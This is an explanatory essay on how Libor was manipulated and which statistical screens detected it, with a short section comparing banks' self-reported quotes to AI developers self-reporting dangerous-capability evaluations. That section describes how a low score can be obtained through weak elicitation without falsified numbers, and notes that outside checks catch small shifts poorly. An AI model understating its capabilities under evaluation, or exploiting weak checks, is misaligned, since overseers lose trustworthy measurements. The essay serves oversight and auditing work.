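# Libor and self-reported AI safety results: which manipulation screens worked, and which would carry over

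## How Libor was set, and why its story bears on AI safety results

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a family of benchmark interest rates that represented what large banks would pay to borrow from one another on a given day. Lenders, companies and traders worldwide wrote it into their contracts, so the interest due on a loan rose and fell with the published figure. Each bank submitted an estimate of its own borrowing cost, which outsiders had no direct way to check, and some banks deliberately skewed their estimates for years. Economists built statistical tests to detect this, and later settlements with regulators revealed enough of the banks' records to check those tests.

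The Libor case raises the question of whether statistics can expose dishonest reporting when the party that reports a measurement is also its subject and nobody else sees the true value. The same question applies to companies that develop AI, because they test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. How far the methods used on Libor carry over to AI depends a good deal on how the rate was set.

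### A question about a loan that nobody had to make

Hou and Skeie (2014), in *LIBOR*, a short history from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, trace the idea of Libor to 1969, when the banker Minos Zombanakis arranged an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran and based the interest on the funding costs that a set of reference banks reported. By the mid-1980s the reporting banks were also borrowing heavily through contracts of this kind, so a lower figure saved them money. They therefore had a conflict of interest before the British Bankers' Association, their trade body, took charge of the rate in 1986 to put it on a more formal footing.

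Libor for each currency was calculated from the answers of a panel of banks. From 1998 the association asked each bank at what rate it could borrow just before 11 a.m. in London, if it asked other banks for offers and accepted one in a reasonable market size. The banks answered for 15 loan lengths, from overnight to one year. A bank's quote is its answer for one currency and one loan length on one day.

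Banks did not have to base their Libor quotes on actual loans. In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays, one of the panel banks. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) states that quotes were not averages of the rates a bank had paid that day. They required subjective judgement, which was supposed to concern only borrowing and lending between banks. In Hou and Skeie's example, a bank could claim that it was able to borrow $100 million for three months at 3.5 per cent without producing any evidence.

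The rule was this loose for a practical reason. Banks do not borrow in every currency for every length of time each day, so a rule that accepted only real transactions would have left some rates blank. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the British government's inquiry into the rate, found very little trading behind many of the published figures. The lack of trading also made the quotes hard to corroborate, and the review found that no standard procedure for corroborating them existed. The ground truth, meaning the value a quote was supposed to state, was sometimes a price that no one had paid, so even an investigator with access to every bank's records might have found a range of defensible answers.

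The data company Thomson Reuters collected the quotes, checked them for gross errors and worked out the average. It published the average and each bank's quote the same day.

The review estimated that contracts with a total notional value of at least $300 trillion were tied to Libor. Notional value is the amount on which the parties calculate interest, and it is far more than ever changes hands. The estimate is rough because the review assumed that half of all the relevant contracts used Libor, and other published estimates ran as high as $800 trillion. Interest rate swaps made up more than half of the total. In a simple swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a floating rate, which resets every few months to that day's Libor. Three-month dollar Libor was by far the most used rate, and most of the research examines it.

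### What one bank could do to the average

The published rate was a trimmed mean, an average taken after dropping the highest and lowest reports. Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 banks. Thomson Reuters ranked their quotes, dropped the top four and the bottom four, and averaged the eight in the middle. Here are 16 invented quotes, one basis point apart (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point):

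| Group | Quotes (per cent) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Four lowest | 5.26, 5.27, 5.28, 5.29 | dropped |
| Middle eight | 5.30, 5.31, 5.32, 5.33, 5.34, 5.35, 5.36, 5.37 | averaged: 5.335 |
| Four highest | 5.38, 5.39, 5.40, 5.41 | dropped |

The spacing in this example is more even than in real submissions, but the width is about right. In the doctoral economics dissertation *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, Youle (2014) measured an average gap of 7.9 basis points between the two edges of the middle group from 2005 to early 2011.

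Suppose the bank at 5.36 wants a lower rate and quotes 5.32 instead. Its quote stays in the middle group of eight, so the average falls by an eighth of 4 basis points, or 0.5. One bank can never move the average further with a 4-basis-point shift. In March 2006 a Barclays trader said the desk had about $80 billion of contracts due to reset on a single day. On that sum, half a basis point over three months is worth $80 billion × 0.00005 × ¼, or $1 million.

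If the bank goes lower still, the effect runs out:

| The bank's quote | Published average | Fall in the average | Worth on $80 billion for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.36 (honest) | 5.33500 | none | none |
| 5.32 | 5.33000 | 0.5 basis points | $1 million |
| 5.29 | 5.32625 | 0.875 basis points | $1.75 million |
| 5.20 | 5.32625 | 0.875 basis points | $1.75 million |

At 5.29 the bank's quote equals the fourth-lowest of the other 15. Below that, it drops out of the calculation, the other bank's 5.29 takes its place among the eight, and quoting even lower has no further effect. A quote at this edge is called a pivotal quote, and there is another at the upper end. A quote that drops out still changes the average, because it changes which other quotes count. This explains why some traders asked in their messages for a quote that would get Barclays "kicked out" of the average.

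Trimming works best against accidental errors. In early 1996 one bank on the dollar panel quoted 14 per cent on one day and 20 per cent on two others, which Berkowitz (1998), in *Dealer Polling in the Presence of Possibly Noisy Reporting*, attributed to accident. If the other 15 banks had all quoted, say, 5.5 per cent, a single quote of 20 would have raised a simple average by 91 basis points but left the trimmed mean unchanged. Berkowitz, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, described trimming as a defence against deliberate misreporting as well as honest mistakes, but showed that it has a limit. Dropping four quotes at each end limits the effect of up to four false reports, whatever their size, but a fifth on the same side can move the average by any amount.

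Trimming guards against extreme quotes, but a bank can cheat without submitting one. The bank that moved from 5.36 to 5.32 stayed in the middle of the range. Trimming also doesn't help if many banks lean the same way. If all 16 quote 20 basis points too low, the trimmed mean falls by the full 20. *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil* (Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, 2008) made this point in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, four years before the Barclays fine. It noted that trimming limits the effect of strategic quotes, but that banks can still move the average if they collude or if enough of them change their behaviour.

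### Two reasons to misquote

Lowballing means quoting below one's true borrowing cost to look financially sound. Banks had an incentive to do this because each bank's quote was published the same day. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge saw publication as both encouraging and discouraging honest quotes. It encourages them because customers will penalise a bank for dealing at rates far from the ones it quotes. But once the market doubts a bank's access to cash, a high quote adds to those doubts and may raise the bank's borrowing costs, so the bank has reason to quote less in public than it would pay in private. At Barclays, for example, the FSA found that worries about press coverage repeatedly affected the bank's quotes between September 2007 and May 2009.

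Lowballing always pushes a bank's quote down, and it lasts as long as the bank worries about looking weak. It can be large. Youle quotes a record of a November 2007 call in which Barclays staff thought 5.50 per cent was the right quote but settled on 5.30. Lowballing also need not change the published rate. In the invented panel, a bank whose true cost is 5.60 per cent can quote 5.41, understating its cost by 19 basis points, without changing the average. Barclays argued during the investigation that its quotes were often among the highest and so were left out of the average. Hou and Skeie reply that a bank's quotes should not be judged against those of other banks, since a risky borrower can quote well below its own true cost and still be near the top of the panel. Detecting lowballing therefore requires some outside evidence of what each bank really paid.

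In trader-driven manipulation, a bank shades its quote up or down so that its own contracts pay more. Barclays' derivatives traders knew each day how much a move of one basis point was worth to them, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the quotes to help. The direction depended on the traders' positions, so it could change from one week to the next, or differ between one-month and three-month loans on the same morning. Certain dates mattered more than others because most interest rate futures, which are exchange-traded bets on where a rate will stand, settle on the third Wednesday of March, June, September and December, at the rate published two days before. The shifts were small. According to the FSA, one submitter moved his quotes by one or two basis points to oblige the traders, and thought that Barclays could still have raised money at those rates.

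So the two motives should leave different patterns in the quotes, and Youle's dissertation sets out the most useful difference. A bank with contracts at stake cares about the average. Moving its quote further from the truth raises the risk of detection, and beyond the pivotal quote it no longer shifts the average. Its quotes should therefore cluster at the edge of the middle group, at 5.29 in the example. A bank worried about its reputation cares how its own quote looks. It may well want to stay close to the other banks' quotes, but it has no reason to aim for the fourth-lowest place in particular. An excess of quotes at exactly that place points to trading positions, while a wide gap between a bank's quotes and its outside borrowing costs points to lowballing.

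The difference was less clear in practice. No bank could be sure in advance where the edge would fall, and the trader with $80 billion at stake wanted Barclays to end up safely outside it, so the pile-up would be less sharp. The same bank could also have both motives, with managers who wanted a low quote and a trader who wanted a high one. Still, the contrast in size alone rules out a single test for both. Youle argues that comparisons with other market prices are too coarse to detect a deviation of a basis point or less, and the traders worked on that scale.

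### Screens, power and false alarms

A screen is a statistical test that flags data unlikely to arise from honest reporting. The economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz, who helped build some of the earliest Libor screens, insists that a screen also needs a theory of how cheating would change the data, so that one knows what to look for. In *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens* (2013), a paper for the OECD's competition committee, she sorts screens into two basic kinds.

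One kind of screen looks for improbable events. A casino manager who sees a roulette player win 20 times in a row cannot prove that the player cheated, but has good reason to watch closely. *LIBOR, Screening & Reform*, which Abrantes-Metz (2012) presented to the European Commission, shows that 14 of the 16 banks quoted the same rate, 5.370 per cent, on 8 August 2006. Whether that is suspicious depends on what honest banks would have done. About 65 per cent of the three-month quotes that Youle studied were in whole basis points, which makes ties common, and every bank could read the others' quotes from the day before. The odds in roulette are known, but someone has to model the odds for Libor quotes, so the screen's reliability depends on that model.

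The other kind of screen compares the suspect numbers with a control group. In the 1980s organised crime ran a club that rigged bids for large concrete contracts in New York City, and concrete there cost 70 per cent more than in other American cities. Few other things cost that much more in New York. For Libor, the control must be a price that moves with banks' borrowing costs and that the banks' submitters do not set. But the control can also move for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Many long-standing relationships between market prices broke down in the financial crisis that began in 2007, so a gap that opened in those months could have come from manipulation or from the two prices no longer measuring the same thing.

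A screen can mistakenly flag honest data, which is a false alarm, or miss real manipulation. Abrantes-Metz (2011) points out in *Design and Implementation of Screens and Their Use by Defendants* that reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. A screen's power is the chance that it flags manipulation when it is present. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of banks screened. If a screen wrongly flags an honest bank 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 16 honest banks is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent.

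Screens detect manipulation more reliably when there is more of it. Youle tried his own test, which looks for bunching at the pivotal quote, on simulated panels in which he knew who was manipulating. When manipulation was frequent and strong enough to lower the average by 0.83 basis points, the test caught a manipulating bank 97 to 100 per cent of the time. When it was rarer and weaker, and lowered the average by 0.22 basis points, the test caught one 50 to 60 per cent of the time in samples of 150 or 250 days. The simulations also showed that the test can wrongly flag an honest bank. If that bank's quote happens to be at the edge of the middle group, the manipulators' quotes cluster next to it, and the honest bank looks as bunched as they do.

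A flag is a reason to investigate and proves nothing by itself. Even Abrantes-Metz, who is confident in the method, accepts that a screen cannot show intent to do wrong, and that lawful parallel behaviour can produce the same data as an illegal agreement.

### The parallel with AI evaluations

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Testers might count how many of 100 hacking exercises the model completes, or how often it refuses to help with a weapon. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do. This includes how they word the prompts, which tools they supply, how many attempts they allow, and whether they train the model further for the task (fine-tuning). Suppose a model solves a certain exercise on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure,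 while a tester who allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. Both results are accurate. But safety depends on what a capable person who tried hard could get the model to do, which is hypothetical, as was the rate at which a bank could borrow. A developer that wants a low score can get one by putting less effort into elicitation, without falsifying any results.

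Developers commonly run these tests on their own models and publish the results. Readers see a score and some account of the method, but seldom the full set of runs behind it. The developer is in roughly the same position as a Libor panel bank, with a stake in the answer and better information than anyone who might question it. But the data are much poorer than Libor's. For years, Libor gave economists 16 answers to the same question every business day, all on the same scale. An AI developer publishes a limited set of results for each model, often on tests that other developers skip or run differently. Screens that need a long series of comparable numbers are therefore hard to apply, but even a single reported score can be checked against an outside measurement of the same thing, if one exists.

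## Checks against outside prices, 2007–2012

The earliest Libor screens compared Libor with outside prices. According to Hou and Skeie, perhaps the first public warning came on 3 September 2007, a few weeks into the financial crisis, when Wrightson ICAP reported in its weekly newsletter that Libor looked low. The firm attributed this to a lack of lending between banks and quotes that were slow to move, and did not conclude that anyone was cheating.

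Analysts at Citigroup, one of the panel banks, wrote on 10 April 2008 that Libor might understate real lending costs by 20 to 30 basis points, and a strategist at Credit Suisse, another panel bank, put the figure at 40. Both estimates appear in Berger Montague's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2012), filed on behalf of investors who were suing the banks. It was written to argue the investors' case, but it preserves much of the early evidence.

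On 16 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that some banks were hiding the high rates they paid for short-term loans so as not to look desperate for cash, as The D&O Diary's *A Closer Look at the Libor Scandal* (2012) recounts. The newspaper also reported that the US Federal Reserve had just auctioned $50 billion of one-month loans to banks at an average of 2.82 per cent, 10 basis points above one-month Libor. The Fed's loans should have been cheaper, because banks had to pledge collateral for them, while Libor describes loans without collateral.

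### What default insurance implied about each bank

On 29 May 2008 the Journal's reporters Carrick Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse published a bank-by-bank analysis. They used credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. The yearly price of the insurance is the CDS spread, and it rises when the market thinks the borrower is more likely to fail. Their method rests on a simple approximation:

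borrowing cost ≈ risk-free rate + CDS spread

Suppose a safe three-month investment pays 2.0 per cent a year and insurance against a certain bank's default costs 0.9 per cent. Someone who lends to the bank at 2.7 per cent and buys the insurance keeps 1.8 per cent, less than the safe investment pays. No lender should accept less than about 2.9 per cent, so a quote of 2.7 is 20 basis points too low. If the cost of insurance then rises to 1.4 per cent and the safe rate doesn't change, the quote should rise by about 50 basis points, so a quote that stays flat is suspicious.

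The Journal found that banks' Libor quotes and the price of insuring against their default (the CDS spread) began to diverge in January 2008. Citigroup had the widest average gap, with three-month quotes about 87 basis points below the borrowing cost that its CDS spread implied. (A summary published the same day, CJR's *Opening Bell* (2008), gives 83.) The gap was 70 basis points at WestLB, a German bank, 57 at HBOS, 43 at JPMorgan Chase and 42 at UBS. It was about 30 each at Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland. Three academics reviewed the method at the newspaper's request and called it reasonable.

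The banks' quotes were also oddly similar, staying within 6 basis points of one another even though the cost of insuring against their default varied far more. On the afternoon of 10 March, insurance prices implied that WestLB was nearly twice as likely to default as Credit Suisse, yet the two banks submitted the same quote the next morning. UBS's quote can also be compared directly with what it paid to borrow. In mid-April it paid 2.85 per cent to borrow dollars for three months by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, and on 16 April it quoted 2.73 per cent.

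Libor's movement after the first article is even harder to explain innocently. On 17 April, the day after the article appeared and the British Bankers' Association promised an inquiry, three-month dollar Libor jumped from 2.735 to 2.8175 per cent. Libor for other currencies fell or barely moved. To check whether market news could account for the jump, consultants for the investors' lawyers subtracted the day's change in a separate dollar rate that the Fed published, which left about 8 basis points. According to CJR, the Journal's average gap shrank from about 25 basis points before the April article to 15 after it. If the gap had come only from differences between the insurance and loan markets, a newspaper story should not have narrowed it. Publicity might have prompted banks to update outdated quotes, as the Wrightson explanation would suggest, but the earlier quotes would still have been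 wrong.

The size of each bank's gap is much less certain than its direction. Many researchers use five-year CDS contracts because they are the most heavily traded, but a three-month lender cares only whether the bank will survive the next three months. If traders expect trouble in the third year, the five-year spread will be high, but the fair three-month rate may hardly change. Contracts for a year or less fit better, but they trade so thinly that a dealer's price may come from a model rather than a recent trade.

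In *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, King and Lewis (2020) addressed the mismatch by fitting a curve each day through all the insurance prices available for a bank, with maturities from six months to 30 years, and reading off the spread for the exact length of each Libor loan. They found that default risk made up only about a fifth of the average margin between Libor quotes and a nearly risk-free rate. Most of the rest was a liquidity premium, the extra that lenders charge for tying up cash they may need. After allowing for both, they estimated that misreporting lowered the published rate by as much as 35 basis points at the height of the crisis.

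The shortage of lenders can't explain why banks' quotes were below the sum of the risk-free rate and the CDS spread. A liquidity premium makes borrowing more expensive, so an honest quote should have been above that sum. An innocent explanation has to be that CDS spreads exaggerated the risk of default within three months. That is plausible for some of the gap, especially at the weakest banks, where fears of default within five years were greatest.

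In 2010 Connan Snider and Thomas Youle compared Citigroup's 12-month quotes with the price of one-year insurance against its default (the CDS spread), which largely removes the mismatch between loan and insurance terms. Citigroup cost more to insure than Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi but quoted a slightly lower rate. At times its quote was below its CDS spread alone, so a lender who bought insurance would have locked in a loss. Either Citigroup could not have borrowed at its quoted rate, or the insurance price reflected a good deal besides default risk. The comparison alone is not enough to tell which.

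Other researchers built on the Journal's approach. *Libor Manipulation* (Abrantes-Metz and three co-authors) added a ranking of the banks by CDS spread. *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* (Braml, 2016) constructed a theoretical Libor from insurance prices and found inconsistencies at Barclays and HSBC, two of the banks with the smallest gaps on the Journal's list. The insurance comparison is therefore better evidence that quotes were too low in general than of which bank was the worst offender.

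Starting from the risk-free rate also matters because the level of Libor mostly follows central bank policy. Three-month Libor fell from 5.62 per cent at the end of August 2007 to 2.735 per cent in mid-April 2008, as the Fed cut its rate and the banks grew riskier. The investors' consultants left out the risk-free rate in another test, which correlated each bank's quotes with an estimate of its probability of default. They found that the quotes tended to fall as the probability rose and took this as a sign of lowballing, but honest quotes could have produced the same negative correlation.

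### What the dollar market was paying

Libor can also be compared with other rates for the same kind of loan, such as those on Eurodollars, which are dollars on deposit outside the United States. Eurodollar dealers post a bid, the rate at which they will borrow, and a higher offer, the rate at which they will lend. Libor was defined in terms of offers, so banks' quotes should have been above the bid.

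Before August 2007, banks' Libor quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above dealers' bids, according to Youle. Then they dropped below the bids and stayed 10 to 40 basis points too low until the late summer of 2011. If the quotes were accurate, a panel bank could have borrowed at its own quoted rate, lent to a dealer at the higher bid and kept the difference for about four years. The gap began to close after news that UBS was cooperating with antitrust authorities, and Youle thinks this looks like the break-up of a cartel.

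Berger Montague ran a similar comparison with the Eurodollar deposit rate that the Fed published:

| Period | Three-month Libor compared with the Fed's Eurodollar rate |
|---|---|
| January 2006 to 7 August 2007 | less than 1 basis point apart on average; below it on 3 of 393 days |
| 31 August 2007 to 15 September 2008 | 12 basis points below on average |
| 30 September 2008 | 195 basis points below |
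| October 2008 to 17 May 2010 | 38 basis points below on average |

The investors' lawyers argued that only collusion could have produced such a dramatic change. But the close match before the crisis supports that argument less than it seems to. The Fed's rate also covered banks outside the Libor panel, whose members were among the largest and most creditworthy. When no bank seems likely to fail, strong and weak banks pay almost the same interest, so the difference in membership hardly affects the rates. Once lenders start charging riskier banks more, the two rates can diverge even if every bank reports honestly.

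Timing also affects the comparison. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge explain that the Fed's figure came from a broker at about 9.30 am in New York, normally three and a half hours after banks submitted their quotes in London. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the Fed's rate climbed from 3 to 5 per cent in three days. Some of the very large gaps in those weeks may come from this time difference, but it can hardly explain a gap that lasted for years.

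Gyntelberg and Wooldridge also looked at other currencies, and their figures give some idea of how often this screen might raise a false alarm. Between the first seven months of 2007 and the following six, the Fed's rate moved from 1 basis point below dollar Libor to 6.7 above it. In Canadian dollars, the local benchmark moved twice as far in the opposite direction, from 7.4 above Libor to 8.4 below. Lowballing by Libor banks would have made the local rate look high, so it can't explain the Canadian figures. Rates meant to measure nearly the same thing were drifting apart by 10 basis points or more for other reasons.

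The Eurodollar comparison is also limited for judging individual banks, because it subtracts the same market rate from every quote. From August 2007 to May 2010, all 16 banks had average quotes below the Fed's rate, by between 25 basis points (Barclays, among others) and 35 (JPMorgan Chase and WestLB). That ranking shows only which banks quoted higher or lower. A weak bank that should have quoted far above the market looks no worse than a strong bank that submitted the same number. Insurance prices are noisier, but they at least differ from bank to bank.

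In June 2008 the broker ICAP launched a rival survey, the New York Funding Rate, and published the answers without the banks' names. A bank could report a high rate without looking weak, which removed the main motive for underreporting. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, reports that in the months before Lehman's collapse Libor was on average no more than 1.5 basis points below this rate. Afterwards the gap widened sharply and lasted at least a year. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because the new survey asked about a typical bank and a rate midway between bid and offer, which would normally be slightly lower than an offer. Even so, the small gap before Lehman's collapse suggests that the Eurodollar comparison overstated underreporting in the summer of 2008.

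### Bids at the Fed and loans in payment records

In *A Comparison of Libor to Other Measures of Bank Borrowing Costs* (2012), Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery compared Libor quotes with two sources of evidence on what banks would pay, or had paid, to borrow money. Youle summarises their results.

The first outside price came from the Fed's Term Auction Facility, which began lending to banks in December 2007, mainly for 28 days. Each bank bid the interest rate it was willing to pay, so investigators could compare its bid with its own one-month Libor quote without relying on default-insurance prices or past relationships between markets. A bank that could borrow without collateral at its quoted rate had little reason to offer the Fed more for a loan that required collateral. Yet on 22 September 2008, a week after Lehman's bankruptcy, the auction rate was 3.75 per cent and one-month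 Libor was 3.18 per cent.

The second source was Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments between banks. Its records do not label loans, so the researchers had to infer them. *Identifying Term Interbank Loans from Fedwire Payments Data* (Kuo, Skeie and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that looks for a payment from bank A to bank B and a slightly larger payment back on a later date. If A sends $100 million and receives $100.225 million 30 days later, the extra $225,000 corresponds to interest of 2.70 per cent a year. The program keeps only pairs whose implied rate is a whole number of basis points, as market convention requires, which removes many coincidental matches.

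The two sources gave a narrower result than the Eurodollar rates had. Libor quotes were 10 to 30 basis points too low just after the investment bank Bear Stearns failed and was taken over by JPMorgan Chase in March 2008, and again just after Lehman failed six months later. At other times Kuo, Skeie and Vickery could not statistically distinguish the quotes from the comparison rates. They were cautious even about the gaps they found and, as Hou and Skeie note, discussed many possible causes besides misreporting.

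These data answer the objection about five-year insurance, because the loans ran for about as long as the Libor loans. They also avoid the distortions of the insurance market. The gap did not persist in calmer months, so it is unlikely that the auction bids or inferred loan rates were always too high.

Bids at the Fed's auctions only partly answer the objection about illiquid markets. A bank might truthfully say that it could borrow a modest sum at 3.18 per cent, and still bid more at the Fed because nobody would lend it the billions it needed. The Libor question never defined its "reasonable market size". The bids also reflected more than the price of credit. Research described in a news report by Steven K. Beckner found that on average 56 per cent of bidders between December 2007 and September 2008 offered more than the rate at the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for emergency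 loans. They seem to have paid extra to avoid the stigma of using it. A bank with ready access to cheaper market loans would still have had no need to pay that premium, but a bid doesn't exactly measure a bank's borrowing cost.

The payment records are also imperfect. Kuo and colleagues found that before the crisis the inferred rates bunched tightly around Libor, which random pairs of payments would not do. But their filters would have missed about 30 per cent of the genuine loans in a broker's records. A bank in the payment system may also be acting for someone else, so they draw no conclusions about what any individual bank paid. After Lehman failed, lending fell and the rates on the remaining loans varied much more. An average of those rates may better reflect the banks that could still find lenders than the whole panel.

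Finding no difference at other times does not show that the banks quoted honestly then, because the data are so noisy that quotes could have been several basis points too low without the difference showing up. The auction and payment evidence supports substantial lowballing in the two worst episodes, but it gives much less support to the claim that Libor was 10 to 40 basis points too low continuously for four years.

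### Why small shifts stayed hidden

These comparisons could not detect the shifts of one or two basis points that traders asked for. Even in the calm years, quotes ranged from 6 to 12 basis points above the Eurodollar bid, so a bank that lowered its quote from 9 to 8 basis points above the bid stayed well within that range.

Suppose the gap on a bank's honest days varies with a standard deviation of 2 basis points, which roughly fits that range. A screen that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest days would flag only quotes at least 3.3 basis points below the usual level. If the bank shaded its quote down by 1 basis point, the screen would catch it only about 13 per cent of the time, but it would almost always catch a shift of 20 basis points. The noise was far greater during the crisis, which made small shifts even harder to detect.

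If daily errors were independent, averaging over 100 days would reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 basis points, enough to detect a constant shift of one basis point. But the gaps between market rates widened and stayed wide for months, so 100 days contained much less information than this calculation assumes. The direction in which traders pushed the quotes also varied. If a bank raised its quote by one basis point on 50 days and lowered it by one on another 50, its average gap would not change.

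## Checks on the pattern of the quotes, 2008–2012

Outside prices were too noisy to expose small shifts, so economists also looked for oddities in the quotes themselves. They took the idea from the study of cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. An outsider who doesn't know the firms' costs can rarely tell whether their prices are too high, but can easily check whether they are unusually steady.

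### The frozen perch cartel

Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, examined a group of suppliers who rigged their bids for frozen seafood sold to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The conspiracy fell apart in 1988 after reports of an investigation, which gave the economists a before and an after for one product, frozen perch:

| Weekly price of frozen perch | During the conspiracy | After it collapsed |
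|---|---|---|
| Mean, dollars per pound | 3.54 | 2.97 |
| Standard deviation, dollars per pound | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 2.2% | 9.5% |

The average price fell by only 16 per cent, but price variability more than tripled. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but by about half, too little to explain the increase in price variability. In economic theory, a cartel's prices may be steady for two reasons. Members have to coordinate every price change, which is costly, and they may pass on only part of a change in costs so that customers don't notice the cartel.

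The economists then applied the screen to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, looking for neighbouring stations with high, steady prices, and found none. They could not tell whether the stations were competing or the screen had missed a cartel, and they remained unsure whether screening was a good use of an enforcement agency's resources.

The reasoning fits Libor less well than it fits perch. Banks submitted new quotes every morning anyway, so changing one took no extra effort, and conspirators who feared a screen could have added half a basis point here and there. The Libor screen also relied mainly on differences between banks' quotes on the same day, whereas the perch study followed one price over time. A bank that shades its quote to please a trader moves away from the other banks, which widens those differences.

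### Three tests of the dollar panel

Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Michael Kraten, Albert Metz and Gim Seow finished the first draft of *Libor Manipulation* in August 2008, and the Journal of Banking & Finance published it in 2012. They mostly used one-month dollar Libor and split the data into three periods: January to 8 August 2007, before the crisis; from then until 16 April 2008; and the six weeks after news broke that the British Bankers' Association would investigate.

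The researchers first tested the level of one-month Libor by predicting it from the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to one another overnight and which the Fed steers towards a target. Over a long period the two rates moved almost one for one, and the federal funds rate accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in Libor. Libor did not depart significantly from the prediction.

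Most of that close fit comes from both rates following Fed policy up and down by several percentage points. As a rough estimate, if 2 per cent of the variance is unexplained, the typical prediction error is √0.02, or 0.14, times Libor's standard deviation. That standard deviation was around 2 percentage points over the study's period, which began in 1990. The typical error is therefore about 28 basis points, and a band that holds 95 per cent of days without manipulation extends about 55 basis points either side of the prediction. Even if Libor's standard deviation was only 1.5 points, the band would extend about 42 basis points either side.

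Bids at the Fed and inferred loans suggested a shortfall of 10 to 30 basis points in the worst weeks of 2008, which is well within that band. With a typical error of 28 basis points, the test would flag a 30-point shortfall on a given day about 19 per cent of the time. It would flag a 10-point shortfall 6 to 7 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it would flag an honest quote.

The test also had the wrong baseline for a crisis. From August 2007, lenders charged banks much more for term loans than the expected overnight rate. *What drives interbank rates?* (Michaud and Upper, 2008) documents this for dollars, euros and sterling. If the honest margin over the federal funds rate rose by 50 basis points and banks understated their costs by 20, Libor would still be 30 points above its old relation to the federal funds rate, and the test would find no shortfall. So the first test could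 rule out a gross distortion, but it had almost no power to detect the lowballing that other researchers were reporting.

The second test measured the spread of quotes across banks each day. In the first period, the spread was not statistically different from zero, and most banks were in the group used for the average on more than 95 per cent of days. Only eight of the sixteen quotes were averaged each day, so this figure makes sense only if banks whose quotes tied with an averaged quote were also counted as in the group. After 8 August 2007 the quotes spread out.

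For the third test, the researchers ranked the banks by their quotes and by their CDS spreads. In the first period, Citigroup's quotes were in the lower half of the panel 100 per cent of the time, while its CDS spread was in the lower half only 3.3 per cent of the time. This mismatch shows that Citigroup's quotes didn't reflect its relative risk, but the discrepancy in early 2007 may have been tiny, because ranks don't measure the size of differences. When nearly all the quotes are the same, a bank's rank depends on a fraction of a basis point or on how the ranking treats ties. The CDS ranking has a similar weakness if the spreads are close together.

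A comparison that takes size into account is more informative, especially once the banks' risks had diverged. For each day, Michaud and Upper tested whether banks with higher CDS spreads quoted higher three-month rates. They found no significant relationship in any of the three currencies. The middle half of the quotes rarely spanned more than 2 basis points even at the height of the turmoil in late 2007, though people in the market told Michaud and Upper that the rates banks actually paid varied more than usual. Michaud and Upper took the result as a sign that banks' need for cash mattered more than their risk of default. That could explain why quotes did not follow default risk, but it does not so easily explain why banks with different needs for cash would quote almost the same rate.

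"Libor Manipulation?", which reported the three tests, cautiously concluded that some individual quotes were odd, but that the evidence was "inconsistent with an effective manipulation of the level of the Libor". The finding about individual quotes rests on the second and third tests, while the finding about the level depends heavily on the first, which could not have detected a shortfall of 20 basis points.

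### Why honest banks might quote the same rate

In March 2012 two of the four researchers went much further. Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012), in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, traced the clustering back to August 2006. One-month Libor then stayed nearly constant for a year, and the eight quotes that made up the average were almost identical every day. Their case rests largely on what the 16 banks quoted over five business days:

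| August 2006 | Most common quote (per cent) | Banks that submitted it | Highest minus lowest quote (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 5.405 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 4 August | 5.420 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 7 August | 5.370 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 8 August | 5.370 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 9 August | 5.330 | 12 | 1.5 |

Abrantes-Metz and Metz considered three explanations. The banks might have arrived at the same number independently, but they differed in size, assets and funding, so their costs should have been similar but not identical. They might have learned to follow one another without any agreement, which is known as tacit collusion and is generally legal. The quotes should then have converged gradually, but their spread collapsed suddenly. The banks also submitted their quotes without seeing the others' for that day, yet on 9 August twelve of them moved to 5.330, a number that none had used on the previous four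 business days. That left explicit collusion as the most likely explanation, though it was not proven.

They do not mention the Fed's decision on 8 August. The Fed had raised its target for the federal funds rate to 5.25 per cent on 29 June (Federal Reserve, *FOMC statement*, 2006). On 8 August, hours after the banks had submitted that day's quotes, it announced that it would leave the target unchanged. In a Federal Reserve survey, bond dealers were more uncertain about this decision, and disagreed about it more, than for any other meeting since September 2005.

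A one-month loan agreed on the morning of 8 August therefore carried some risk that rates would rise by a quarter of a point (25 basis points) almost at once. If banks put the chance at 16 per cent, that risk would add 0.16 × 25, or 4 basis points, to a fair quote. The announcement removed the risk, and the most common quote fell by 4 basis points the next morning.

The number 5.330 also has an ordinary explanation. Abrantes-Metz and Metz note that two banks had last quoted it on 30 June, the day after the Fed set its target at 5.25. A one-month loan made then would end before the August meeting. On 9 August the target was still 5.25 and the next meeting was not until 20 September, so a one-month loan would again end before any scheduled change in the target. Banks facing the same conditions quoted the same number again, about 8 basis points above the target.

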